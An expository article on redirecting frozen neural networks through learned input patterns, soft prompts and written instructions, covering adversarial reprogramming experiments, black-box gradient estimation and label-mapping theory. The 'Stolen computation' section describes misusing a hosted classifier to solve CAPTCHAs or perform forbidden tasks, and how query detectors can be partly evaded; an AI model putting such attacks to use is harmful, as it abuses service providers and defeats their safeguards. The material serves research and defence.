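# Redirecting frozen neural networks with learned inputs and written instructions

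## Frozen networks and the inputs that redirect them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network performs some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Someone who later wants the network to perform a different task can train it further, which changes the weights, or keep the weights fixed and change the inputs and how they interpret the outputs. A network adapted in the second way is called a frozen model.

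Three lines of work redirect a frozen network by changing its input. Model reprogramming surrounds each input with a learned pattern. It began as an attack, in an experiment that made an image classifier count squares. Prompt tuning learns a short series of vectors and places it before a language model's input. Instruction prompts are ordinary text, like the requests people type to a chatbot. The three methods developed in different research communities, each with its own vocabulary, and researchers have only recently tried to describe them as a single technique.

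### What stays fixed and what changes

The smallest working part of a network, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The intermediate values a are the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights of a frozen model stay fixed.

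An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a probability for each category it knows. Text needs an extra step because a network can only work with numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the glossary in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) puts one token at roughly 0.75 English words. The language model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the rest of the network works only with vectors. The model finally outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network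 again, repeating the process to produce sentences.

The lookup table has a limited number of rows, but the space of possible vectors is continuous, so almost no point in it is the embedding of a token. An engineer with access to the model's internals can feed it these other vectors directly, which someone typing text can't do.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. It is about 0.82 if that probability was 0.44 and about 2.53 if it was 0.08. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with a new gradient. Jurafsky and Martin describe this process as adjusting all the weights, including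 the embedding table.

The same calculation works for inputs. Weights and inputs are interchangeable in the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so one can hold the w's fixed and calculate how the loss would change with the x's. Gradient descent on the inputs of a frozen model is the main technique behind both reprogramming and prompt tuning. It requires gradients, so people with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs, have to use many queries to estimate which way to change the input, or write the input by hand.

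### Changing the weights after all

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new task produces another complete copy of the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, each copy has 175 billion weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original weight matrix W₀ as it was and trained an addition to it, so that the matrix in use becomes

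W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The engineer picks the rank r, which is small. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 entries, so a square weight matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304, or about 0.07% of that. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues report that the trained numbers can be as few as 0.01% of the weights, and that the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

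Hu and colleagues call the original weights, W₀, frozen, and LoRA training does leave them unchanged. But an operator can add the learned update, BA, to W₀ and run the sum as an ordinary model, so the input passes through different weights from those pretraining produced. LoRA therefore belongs with fine-tuning. Its performance is less settled than the first results suggested. Hu and colleagues found that it matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning on the models they tried. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, states that LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning, and cites evidence that it also erases less of what the model learned earlier.

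### Three ways to leave them alone

*Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) describes how a frozen image classifier can be reprogrammed to diagnose autism from graphs of how activity in different brain regions correlates. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the simplest set-up, researchers place the brain data in the middle of an otherwise blank image and use training to find pixel values for the blank part. Those learned pixels are the program, and they are the same for every patient. Reprogramming also needs an output mapping, a rule that turns the classifier's answers into answers for the new task. In this example, the categories for tench, goldfish and hammerhead shark stand for "autism", another group of categories stands for "no autism", and the score for each diagnosis is the average probability of its group. The fish categories have no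 medical meaning, but training shapes the program so that the classifier tends to assign autistic patients' brain data to them.

A shop that wants a language model to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable could use prompt tuning. Its engineers would collect reviews with known answers, put 100 adjustable vectors before the embeddings of each review, and train only those vectors by gradient descent. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt. They need not correspond to any words, because gradient descent can move them to points between the embeddings of real tokens or far away from them. A related method learns a prefix, which supplies extra vectors to the attention mechanism in every layer, where each position in the text draws information from the others.

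A soft prompt is much smaller than the model it redirects. If each vector has 4,096 entries, a soft prompt of 100 vectors contains 409,600 numbers, which is about 0.006% of the number of weights in a 7-billion-weight model. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up about 800 kilobytes and the model 14 gigabytes.

Jurafsky and Martin give a simple example of an instruction prompt, "Translate the following sentence into Hindi", followed by the sentence to translate. An instruction prompt may contain directions, worked examples or both. When the examples improve the model's performance on the task, this is called in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin state that it changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. Developers also put their own instruction prompt, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types.

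A written prompt takes far less storage than a soft prompt of equal length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 16 bits, so 100 tokens fit into roughly 200 bytes, about four thousand times less than the soft prompt above. A short text can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, but the difference in size shows how much more finely a learned vector can be adjusted. Any prompt made of real tokens is a hard prompt, even if a person can't make sense of it.

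### One formula for all three

Chen's account of reprogramming has two added parts, one before the frozen model and one after it. IBM Research's *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a tutorial for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, presents a framework that extends this arrangement to prompts of every kind. In symbols:

new behaviour = O ∘ f ∘ I

The small circles mean "applied after", so the result for an input x is O(f(I(x))). The function I turns an input for the new task into something the model f can process, and O turns f's output into an answer to the new task. Because f is frozen, all the adaptation happens in I and O.

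Another example from Jurafsky and Martin uses a plain text prompt to classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" as positive or negative. The sentence is the input x, which I inserts into a longer text to form the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". The language model f then gives probabilities for the next token. O turns this text continuation into a classification by keeping only the probabilities for "positive" and "negative" and returning the more likely word. For a translation request, the model's output is already the answer, so O can return it unchanged.

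The framework sorts methods by four choices, one of which is whether a designer writes the change to the input or learns it from data. Writing needs no training and works with black-box access. Learning tends to perform better, but it usually needs gradients and often hundreds or thousands of examples.

The designer also chooses where to make the change. Anyone can alter the raw input, which is pixels or text. Changing the embeddings, one step further in, requires some access to the model's internals, and changing the activations in the hidden layers beyond them requires full access. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, also works in the hidden layers.

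Methods also differ in how they combine the change with the input. They can add it number by number, as when a learned pattern is laid over an image. They can concatenate it, joining it to the front or back of the input or around the edge. Or they can use a function to compute the altered input from the original.

The last step is the output mapping, O. When f's answers are already in the right form, O leaves them unchanged. For generated text, O may be a fixed rule that extracts the answer, such as the last number in a worked solution. Classifiers more often need either label mapping, which assigns old categories to new ones by counting how often they occur together, or a small learned layer that computes each new score as a weighted sum of the old ones.

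| Family | Written or learned | Where it enters | How it combines | Usual output mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reprogramming | Learned | Raw input or embeddings | Added, concatenated or computed | Label mapping or a learned layer |
| Prompt tuning | Learned | Embeddings or hidden layers | Concatenated or computed | None, a fixed rule or a learned layer |
| Instruction prompts | Written | Raw input | Mostly concatenated | None or a fixed rule |

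The rows overlap a good deal. Soft prompting and a reprogramming method that inserts learned vectors among a text's embeddings can be the same operation. Some methods also fit no row neatly. For example, a prompt whose words are found by a search algorithm is learned, like a program, but consists of real tokens, like an instruction.

The framework's proponents build on this overlap. They hold that the families are variations on one principle and differ only in the settings of I and O. The IBM Research tutorial calls them "principled instances of a shared underlying idea". It also makes the much stronger claim that the framework explains how and why modern parameter-efficient fine-tuning works. A formula that describes a set of methods doesn't yet explain why any of them succeeds, and the proponents concede that no theory predicts which new tasks a given frozen model can take on. They also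 leave open whether reprogramming reuses features the network already has or gets it to perform new computations.

Others classify these methods differently. In computer vision, the survey *Prompt-Based Adaptation in Large-Scale Vision Models* finds that researchers use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably, and proposes a unified framework to distinguish them.

The boundary of the reprogrammability framework is also unclear. Its proponents classify both retrieval and adapters as changes that a function computes. In retrieval, software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, while adapters are small trained layers inserted between the layers of the original network. Retrieval fits well enough, since the documents arrive as input. Adapters are harder to place. Hu and colleagues treat them as an alternative to prompt methods and measured how much the extra layers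 slow the network. On a medium-sized GPT-2 processing one short text at a time, two adapter designs raised the running time from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 and 25.8. If new trained layers in the middle of a network count as a change to its input, LoRA may qualify too. Before its matrices are merged into the original weights, LoRA adds the computed vector BAx to the activation W₀x, which is a learned change to a hidden layer whose original weights stay frozen.

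Regulators face a version of the same problem, because the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems that contain them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. They tested this distinction on each part of a language model product, including weights, prompts, retrieval and adapters. The distinction can decide who is liable. In a Chinese case they discuss, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had built around the model had elicited the behaviour.

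## An image classifier made to count squares

Three researchers at Google Brain ran the first experiments on model reprogramming while looking for a new kind of attack. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) repurposed six ImageNet classifiers without changing their weights. They added a border of coloured pixels to the input, which made the classifiers count squares, read handwritten digits and sort small photographs into ten categories.

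### The frame and the labels

The counting images are 36 pixels wide and 36 high. Each contains between one and ten white squares, and each square occupies one of 16 positions on a grid. The researchers placed this small image in the middle of a 299×299 image, where it takes up about 1.4% of the area, and filled the rest with the program:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. M is a mask with 0 in the centre and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of the pixel values in the networks' training images. Because tanh(0) = 0, the program is blank in the centre and leaves the squares untouched. The frame around the centre contains 264,315 adjustable numbers. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask to make the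 pictures easier to interpret, but the method doesn't require it.

They fixed the output mapping in advance by assigning the first ten ImageNet categories to the counts from 1 to 10. "Tench" stands for one square, "goldfish" for two, "white shark" for three, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten. Gradient descent then adjusted W to reduce this loss:

loss = −log p(label for the correct count) + λ‖W‖²

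As with a language model's loss, the first term is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The second term is a small constant λ times the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W. It penalises extreme values, which makes the program less likely to fit accidental features of the training images.

Training for the counting task took up to 100,000 steps. Using the finished program takes the attacker almost no computation beyond running the classifier. The attacker adds the stored frame to each new image, runs the classifier on it, and looks up which count the predicted category stands for.

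### Results on four tasks

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for every network and task. The percentages below are the share of correct answers, and for the last three tasks they come from test images not used to train the program.

| Network | Counting squares | Handwritten digits | Digits with shuffled pixels | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 |
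| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 |

Counting is the most striking of these results and probably the weakest evidence. With 16 positions and at most ten squares, only 58,650 different images are possible, so many of the 100,000 test images may have repeated arrangements from training. The squares also all look alike, so the overall brightness of the patch very likely reveals the count, and a network could use it to get the right answer without detecting any squares.

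The digits are a better test. They come from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 for testing. For every network, accuracy on the test images was within one percentage point of accuracy on the training images, so the programs hadn't simply memorised their examples.

The small photographs come from CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include animals and vehicles. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so 59% to 69% is a real but modest result. Elsayed and colleagues compare it to the accuracy of a plain network, with no image-specific design, trained for the task. They couldn't tell whether no better program exists for these networks or gradient descent failed to find one.

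Reprogramming works even when the input inside the frame doesn't look like a picture. Image classifiers develop detectors for edges and textures in their early layers, and handwritten digits have edges too, so reprogramming could have worked because the digits resembled the original images. To test this, the researchers shuffled the digits' pixels until no strokes were left. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, and for four of the six networks it was higher than with intact digits.

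### Why a linear model won't do

Adding a fixed border to an image seems too weak an intervention to change what a network computes. For a linear model it is. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, some of which belong to the image x and some to the program θ:

score = v₁·x + v₂·θ

The program is the same for every image, so v₂·θ is a constant. It can raise or lower all the scores, and with several categories it can favour one over another, but v₁ still determines how the image affects the score. If brighter images get higher scores for "goldfish" relative to "tench", they will under every program. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming must exploit nonlinear interactions between the image and the program.

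A very small nonlinear network is enough to see how this can work. The ReLU is a common choice for the fixed function inside a neuron. It leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value:

f(x) = |x + θ| = ReLU(x + θ) + ReLU(−x − θ)

Let x be any number between −1 and 1. With θ = 2, the sum x + θ is always positive, so only the first neuron is active and the output is x + 2, which rises from 1 to 3 as x goes from −1 to 1. With θ = −2, the sum is always negative, so only the second neuron is active and the output is 2 − x, which falls from 3 to 1. If outputs above 2 mean "yes", the network classifies positive numbers as "yes" with the first program and negative numbers as "yes" with the second. The weights are the same in both cases, and the program, though only an added constant, determines which neuron the input passes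 through.

However, no value of θ makes the output rise twice as fast as x, because neither neuron has a weight of 2. The program can switch between the pieces of the function that the weights already provide and move the point where they meet, but it can't create new pieces. A large network has far more pieces. Elsayed and colleagues cite theoretical work by Maithra Raghu and others, who found that the number of distinct output patterns along a line through the input space can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

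In the image classifiers, the program acts as a bias on the first layer, a constant added to each neuron's weighted sum. These are convolutional networks, in which each early neuron takes input from only a small window of the image, so neurons near the middle of the patch get no input from the frame. The frame and the squares can only interact in later layers, where the windows are wide enough to cover both.

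### Whether the network needs training

If the program selects from what the weights provide, it matters where the weights came from. Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit task on the same six architectures with random, untrained weights. Four of the networks scored between 10% and 19%, close to guessing, and Inception V3 reached 45%. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93%, nearly as high as its trained version. The researchers concluded that the original task matters for reprogramming, but the failures surprised them because random networks should, in theory, have plenty of structure to exploit. Another possible explanation, they suggested, was that the random weights were badly scaled.

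Englert and Lazić followed up this suggestion in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022). The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the activations passing through them using a mean and a variance recorded during training. In an untrained network, the software defaults to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the layers have no effect. Englert and Lazić passed a single batch of 50 random-noise images through each random network, let the layers record the mean and variance of the values they received, and then froze everything without ever training the weights.

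Englert and Lazić tried two ways of combining the digit with the program. One was the frame used in 2018. The other enlarged the digit to the full size of the image and blended it with the program, giving the digit a weight of about 4.6%, so it was only faintly visible. Four of their six architectures also appear in the 2018 experiments. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly. Their figures are averages over five sets of random weights, and their frame results in the table are for a digit about a tenth as wide as the image, close to the 2018 proportions.

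| Network | Trained, frame (Elsayed and colleagues) | Random, frame (Elsayed and colleagues) | Random, normalised, frame (Englert and Lazić) | Random, normalised, blended (Englert and Lazić) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |

So most of the failures of 2018 don't show that random networks are unusable. But the comparison is imperfect, because the two teams used different settings for gradient descent, and Englert and Lazić published no runs with the default normalisation. The fall for ResNet V2 50 from 93% to 77% suggests that such details matter. Luck matters too. Where their results varied widely, Englert and Lazić found that some runs had produced no useful program while others with the same settings succeeded.

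Trained networks also outperform random ones in every row, and their advantage may be larger on harder tasks. With the same blend, random networks reached 70% to 77% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and 43% to 76% on handwritten Japanese characters. But Englert and Lazić didn't reprogram trained networks for these two tasks or try random networks on CIFAR-10.

### What can be proved about random weights

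Englert and Lazić also proved that reprogramming can work on random networks in a simplified case. Their network has one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons with random weights, and its inputs are lists of d numbers. The new task has two classes, represented by two opposite patterns of plus and minus signs. Each example is a copy of its class's pattern, with each sign flipped with a probability somewhat below one half.

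Some of the random neurons push the output towards the right class, and others push it towards the wrong one. The program switches off the unhelpful neurons by subtracting a large amount from their weighted sums, so that their ReLUs almost always output zero. It leaves the helpful neurons' sums unchanged. This is the mechanism of the |x + θ| example on a larger scale. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, of which 50 are unhelpful, the program subtracts about 14 from each unhelpful neuron's sum. Before the subtraction, the sums typically have a magnitude of about 1 when every input is 1 or −1.

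The proof requires k to be no larger than d, because choosing a separate shift for each of k neurons means solving k equations with the program's d adjustable numbers. Under some further conditions on the noise and the size of the inputs, the expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows. The theorem shows that a suitable program exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. It doesn't cover deeper networks or tasks with more than two classes.

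Much more would be possible if one could set the neurons' biases directly. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved that a wide enough network with random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, even if training adjusts only the biases of its hidden neurons. They also tested a network with 32,000 hidden neurons on seven image tasks, keeping the same random weights throughout and learning new biases for each task. On most tasks it did about as well as a fully trained network.

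An input program acts as a first-layer bias, but the images in that experiment have only 784 pixels. A program added to them could therefore set at most 784 of the 32,000 biases independently, and the weights would determine the rest. Englert and Lazić avoid this problem by requiring a narrow network, while the proof by Williams and colleagues relies on an extremely wide one. Neither result shows that inputs alone can make a random network compute arbitrary functions.

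Training can even make reprogramming harder. Englert and Lazić considered their two-layer network after unlimited training on an easy kind of data, in which any two examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of different classes don't. They proved that every neuron then either lines up with one of two directions or becomes negligible, so a program no longer has a variety of neurons to select from. For half of the possible directions of the new task, accuracy falls towards 50% with any program. Deciding beforehand to swap the two output labels only changes which half fails. They left open whether long training has this effect in practice.

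### Reprogramming and the agreement of gradients

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) took up the question in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* after their own attempt at reprogramming failed. They had tried to reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese numerals to recognise the Arabic numerals in MNIST. This looked easier than starting from a classifier of fish and birds, but their best accuracy was 19%.

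Their explanation starts from what each image requires of the program. For image i, the gradient gᵢ lists how the loss would change if each pixel of the frame became slightly brighter. One program has to serve all the images, so what matters is the average gradient g. If the loss were a linear function of the program, the best program would push every pixel as far as it can go in the direction that g favours, and the loss would fall by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. The average is large when the images agree and small when their demands cancel out. Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement with the ratio

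r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁)

Suppose a frame has two pixels, and two images give it gradients of (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average gradient, (1, 0), has size 1 and each individual gradient has size 3, so r is one third. The gradients have the same sign at the first pixel and cancel at the second. If no two images give any pixel gradients of opposite sign, r is 1.

They tested the idea on fourteen combinations of network, original task and new task. The correlation between r and accuracy was 0.98 when they measured r after training the program, but it was not significant when they measured r before training. The two combinations with by far the highest starting values of r, about 92%, involved networks trained on Chinese numerals, and both failed. Before training, a network tends to put all the new images into one or a few categories, so the gradients carry little information about how to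 tell the images apart.

Englert and Lazić object that a correlation with r after reprogramming is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. The results in Zheng and colleagues' own paper also show no threshold for r that holds across set-ups. When they restricted the program for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, to a smaller area, AlexNet still classified 76.5% of the digits correctly with a final r of about 7%. The small network trained on Arabic numerals had a final r of almost 14% but classified only 45% of the Chinese numerals correctly.

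The linear approximation is compatible with the argument that reprogramming needs nonlinearity, because it treats the loss as linear only in the program and allows each image to have its own gradient. In a linear network, the program could only make some categories more common overall. Once each category came up as often as it should, the average gradient would be zero and the program could improve no further. In a nonlinear network, the average gradient at that point can still point to changes in the program that separate the images. But the approximation is most reliable for small changes to the input, and these programs use the full range of pixel values.

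The size and variety of the original training set apparently helped reprogramming, while similarity between the old and new tasks didn't. AlexNet reached 90% accuracy on MNIST digits when reprogrammed after training on ImageNet, but only 21.8% after training on Chinese numerals, barely more than the 20.5% it reached with random weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complex function and the new task is simple, and that even a large network learns only a simple function from a small, easy dataset. This fits the theorem about long training, where the neurons also lose their variety.

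Their results for untrained networks should be treated with more caution. A random EfficientNet, another image classifier, scored 11.8% on the digits, the same as before they trained a program. With recorded normalisation values and a frame of similar proportions, Englert and Lazić got about 88% from a random network of the same family. The 2018 claim that the original task matters therefore holds only in a weaker form. Training on a large and varied dataset makes a network easier to reprogram, but on simple tasks a well-scaled random network can come close to a trained one.

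### How this differs from other attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Usually the attacker computes a small change for one particular image, aiming for either any error or a specific wrong answer. A sticker might cause a self-driving car to react to a stop sign that isn't there. Linear models are vulnerable too, because thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score.

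Some earlier attacks used the same alteration on many images. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a printed patch that makes many classifiers answer "toaster" when it is in view. The patch always produces the same answer, whereas in reprogramming the answer varies with the input, and the attacker doesn't need to know it beforehand. The change to the image can also be large, although Elsayed and colleagues made some programs that were nearly invisible. In one experiment, they hid both the program and the shuffled digit inside an ordinary photograph, and the network still classified the digits, though less accurately.

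The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data. It made almost no difference to reprogramming. An Inception V3 network trained this way classified 97.52% of the digits correctly after reprogramming, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. This complicates a claim in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, which says that networks can be reprogrammed because they are sensitive to small changes in their input. Adversarial training reduces that sensitivity, at least around ordinary photographs. A small patch in a bright frame looks very different from an ordinary photograph, so the network may remain just as sensitive around inputs of that kind.

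Adversarial examples can also fool a reprogrammed network. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, reprogrammed three ImageNet classifiers to recognise traffic signs and then attacked them with slightly altered images. The ordinary classifiers got at most 1.5% of these right. Adversarially trained versions got 13% to 15% right, and 17% to 25% when the program was also trained on altered images. Some of the original network's resistance to altered images therefore carries over to the new task, though it does nothing to prevent the reprogramming.

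### Stolen computation

Elsayed and colleagues thought the most direct misuse would be stealing computation. An attacker could send a company's photo service images containing a program that makes its classifier solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups, and then use the answers to create spam accounts, all at the company's expense. They saw another major danger in someone making a service perform tasks its provider forbids on ethical grounds, and they also mentioned assistants being turned into spies or spam bots. They compared the attack to known exploits in which crafted inputs make ordinary software run unintended computations, but noted that reprogramming gives no access to the computer itself.

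The experiments don't quite match this scenario because they used the networks' weights to calculate gradients, and a thief who had the weights could run the network on their own computer. Later researchers made the threat to online services more realistic by reprogramming models with only black-box access, estimating the gradients from queries.

Those queries can also expose the attack. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) observed in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that estimating a gradient requires sending many nearly identical images. Their detector stores a user's recent queries in compressed form and measures how far each new one is from its nearest neighbours. If the average distance is too small, the service blocks the account, and the attacker has to open another to continue. An attacker can use fewer queries by first training a program on a different network and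 then adjusting it on the target. The detector was less effective against this approach but still worked.

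## Reusing a classifier through its inputs and outputs alone

Reprogramming a model through queries has legitimate uses as well as criminal ones. A hospital may have only a few labelled scans, and the best image classifier it can find may belong to a company that sells predictions but keeps the weights secret, so the hospital can't fine-tune it. *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020) introduced black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR), which trains a program for such a model using only the model's outputs.

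Tsai and colleagues tested BAR on three medical tasks with limited data, which were classifying autism spectrum disorder, detecting the retinal damage that diabetes can cause, and detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. They report that BAR beat the best earlier methods, outperformed baseline transfer-learning methods by a significant margin, and came close to ordinary reprogramming with full access to the model. Reprogramming is best suited to scarce data, because a large network retrained on a few examples easily fits their accidental features. The result doesn't show that reprogramming would still do better if the hospital had plenty of scans and access to the weights.

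The output mapping averages the probabilities of the source labels assigned to each diagnosis, as in the earlier autism example. If the three labels for "autism" get probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, and the three for "no autism" get 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, the averages are 0.20 and 0.10 and the answer is "autism". With several source labels per diagnosis, training can raise the correct diagnosis's score by raising the probability of any of its labels.

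### Estimating a gradient from queries

A closed service reveals no gradients, so BAR estimates them by trial. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, give the formula:

∇ℓ(P) ≈ (d/q) · Σᵢ [(ℓ(P + μuᵢ) − ℓ(P)) / μ] · uᵢ

P is the program, a list of d numbers, and ℓ(P) is the loss computed from the probabilities that the service returns. Each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, q is the number of directions tried, and μ is a small step size. If the loss is 2.00 with the current program and 2.03 after a step of 0.01 in some direction u, the slope in that direction is 3. The estimate then includes 3u, and gradient descent moves the program in the opposite direction. The estimate is multiplied by d because a single random direction recovers, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

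The estimate is very noisy when the program is large. A frame 16 pixels wide around a 192×192 image contains 39,936 adjustable numbers. Fifty random directions would capture about 0.1% of the squared length of the true gradient, so the estimated step would be almost perpendicular to the true one. It would still point slightly downhill on average, and the errors tend to cancel over enough steps, but each step would require 51 queries per training image.

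BlackVIP, a later method, needs only two queries per estimate. It shifts all the numbers at once by a random pattern, then by the reverse of that pattern, and compares the two losses. It also uses a publicly available network to compute a different program for each image.

### Choosing what the old labels mean

The 2018 experiments fixed the label assignment arbitrarily before training, and researchers have since found better ways to choose it. Most of them start from a table of counts. Suppose a frozen classifier gives 100 skin images one of two source labels, A or B:

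| Source label | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 45 |

A random one-to-one assignment is as likely to pair A with "malignant" as with "benign", and pairing A with "malignant" would classify only 15 images correctly. Frequency mapping gives each new class the source label that the model predicts most often for images of that class. Here it gives A to "benign" and B to "malignant", which classifies 85 images correctly.

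An output mapping that receives only the label can't do better. It has to give the same diagnosis to all 50 images labelled A, so it gets at most 40 of them right, and at most 45 of the 50 labelled B. In general, the best achievable score is the sum of each row's largest entry.

The counts apply only to the current program, since training changes which labels the images receive. In 2023, Aochuan Chen and colleagues therefore proposed re-estimating the assignment repeatedly during training. This iterative mapping still pairs each new class with a single source label and does not use the rest of the table.

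Bayesian label mapping, which Chengyi Cai and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the whole table. It converts each row into proportions. An image labelled A is benign with probability 0.8 and malignant with probability 0.2, while for B the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. When the model returns only one label, these proportions lead to the same 85 correct answers. They are more useful when the model returns probabilities. If it gives an image 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, the weighted score for "malignant" is 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.515, and the score for "benign" is 0.485. The mapping classifies the image as malignant even though A is its top label, so the 85% ceiling no longer applies. An extension, BLM+, also uses the probabilities of several top labels when it estimates the proportions.

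If the data owner can do more training, a learned linear layer can replace all these counting rules. Gradient descent sets the layer's weights along with the program.

### What a program can reach

None of these rules guarantees that a suitable program exists. Yang, Tsai and Chen proved a conditional guarantee in *Voice2Series* (2021), where they reprogrammed acoustic models to classify time series. They showed that the error on the new task is at most the model's error on its original task plus a term that grows with the distance between the model's representations of the original data and of the reprogrammed data. If a program makes these representations similar, the bound is close to the original error. If the distance is large, the error on the new task may still be low, because the bound is only an upper limit.

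Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, analyse classifiers that return only their top label, starting from the added parts instead of the frozen model. The input transformation determines which source labels the new images can be assigned, and the output mapping then converts those labels to target labels. In the skin example, the 85% ceiling applies to one program. Another program might move some of the ten malignant images from A to B, which would change the table and raise the ceiling.

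Two kinds of error can remain no matter how many examples are available. One, which Ye and colleagues call information loss, occurs when images of different classes receive the same source label, so no relabelling can separate them. In the example, information loss adds 15 percentage points of error if the images allow a perfect diagnosis.

The other is a restriction on relabelling, when the permitted output mappings don't include the best one. Suppose the classifier splits the images under B between two labels, B₁ (3 benign, 25 malignant) and B₂ (2 benign, 20 malignant). The best output mapping sends both to "malignant" and still gets 85 images right. A one-to-one mapping can send only one of them to "malignant". If it uses B₁ and leaves the B₂ images without a diagnosis, it gets 65 right, so the restriction lowers accuracy by another 20 points.

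For any given program, the total avoidable error is the sum of these two parts:

(best error with any relabelling − best possible error) + (best error with permitted relabellings − best error with any relabelling)

The identity is elementary because the middle quantity cancels. It is useful for diagnosis because information loss calls for a different input transformation, while a restriction calls for a more flexible output mapping. The identity also fits the 2018 result with shuffled digits, because a program can succeed on any inputs as long as images of different classes get different labels.

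### How many examples it takes

With limited data, training may also find a program and mapping that fit the training images by chance. This becomes more likely as the number of ways the system can label those images grows. Ye and colleagues put an upper bound on that number. For m images, let R(m) be the largest number of different lists of source labels that the available input transformations can produce. Let H(m) be the largest number of different lists of new labels that the output mappings can make from any one of those source lists. The complete system can then produce at most R(m) × H(m) labellings.

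The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If training finds the combination with the fewest mistakes on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra error ≤ 4√6 · √([log R(2n) + log H(2n) + log(1/δ)] / n)

The extra error is the difference in error between the system found and the best one possible with the same kinds of program and mapping. Only source labels that the classifier can assign to the images count towards H. If it can assign only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 labels to scans with two possible diagnoses, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to map those labels to diagnoses, compared with as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if every label counted.

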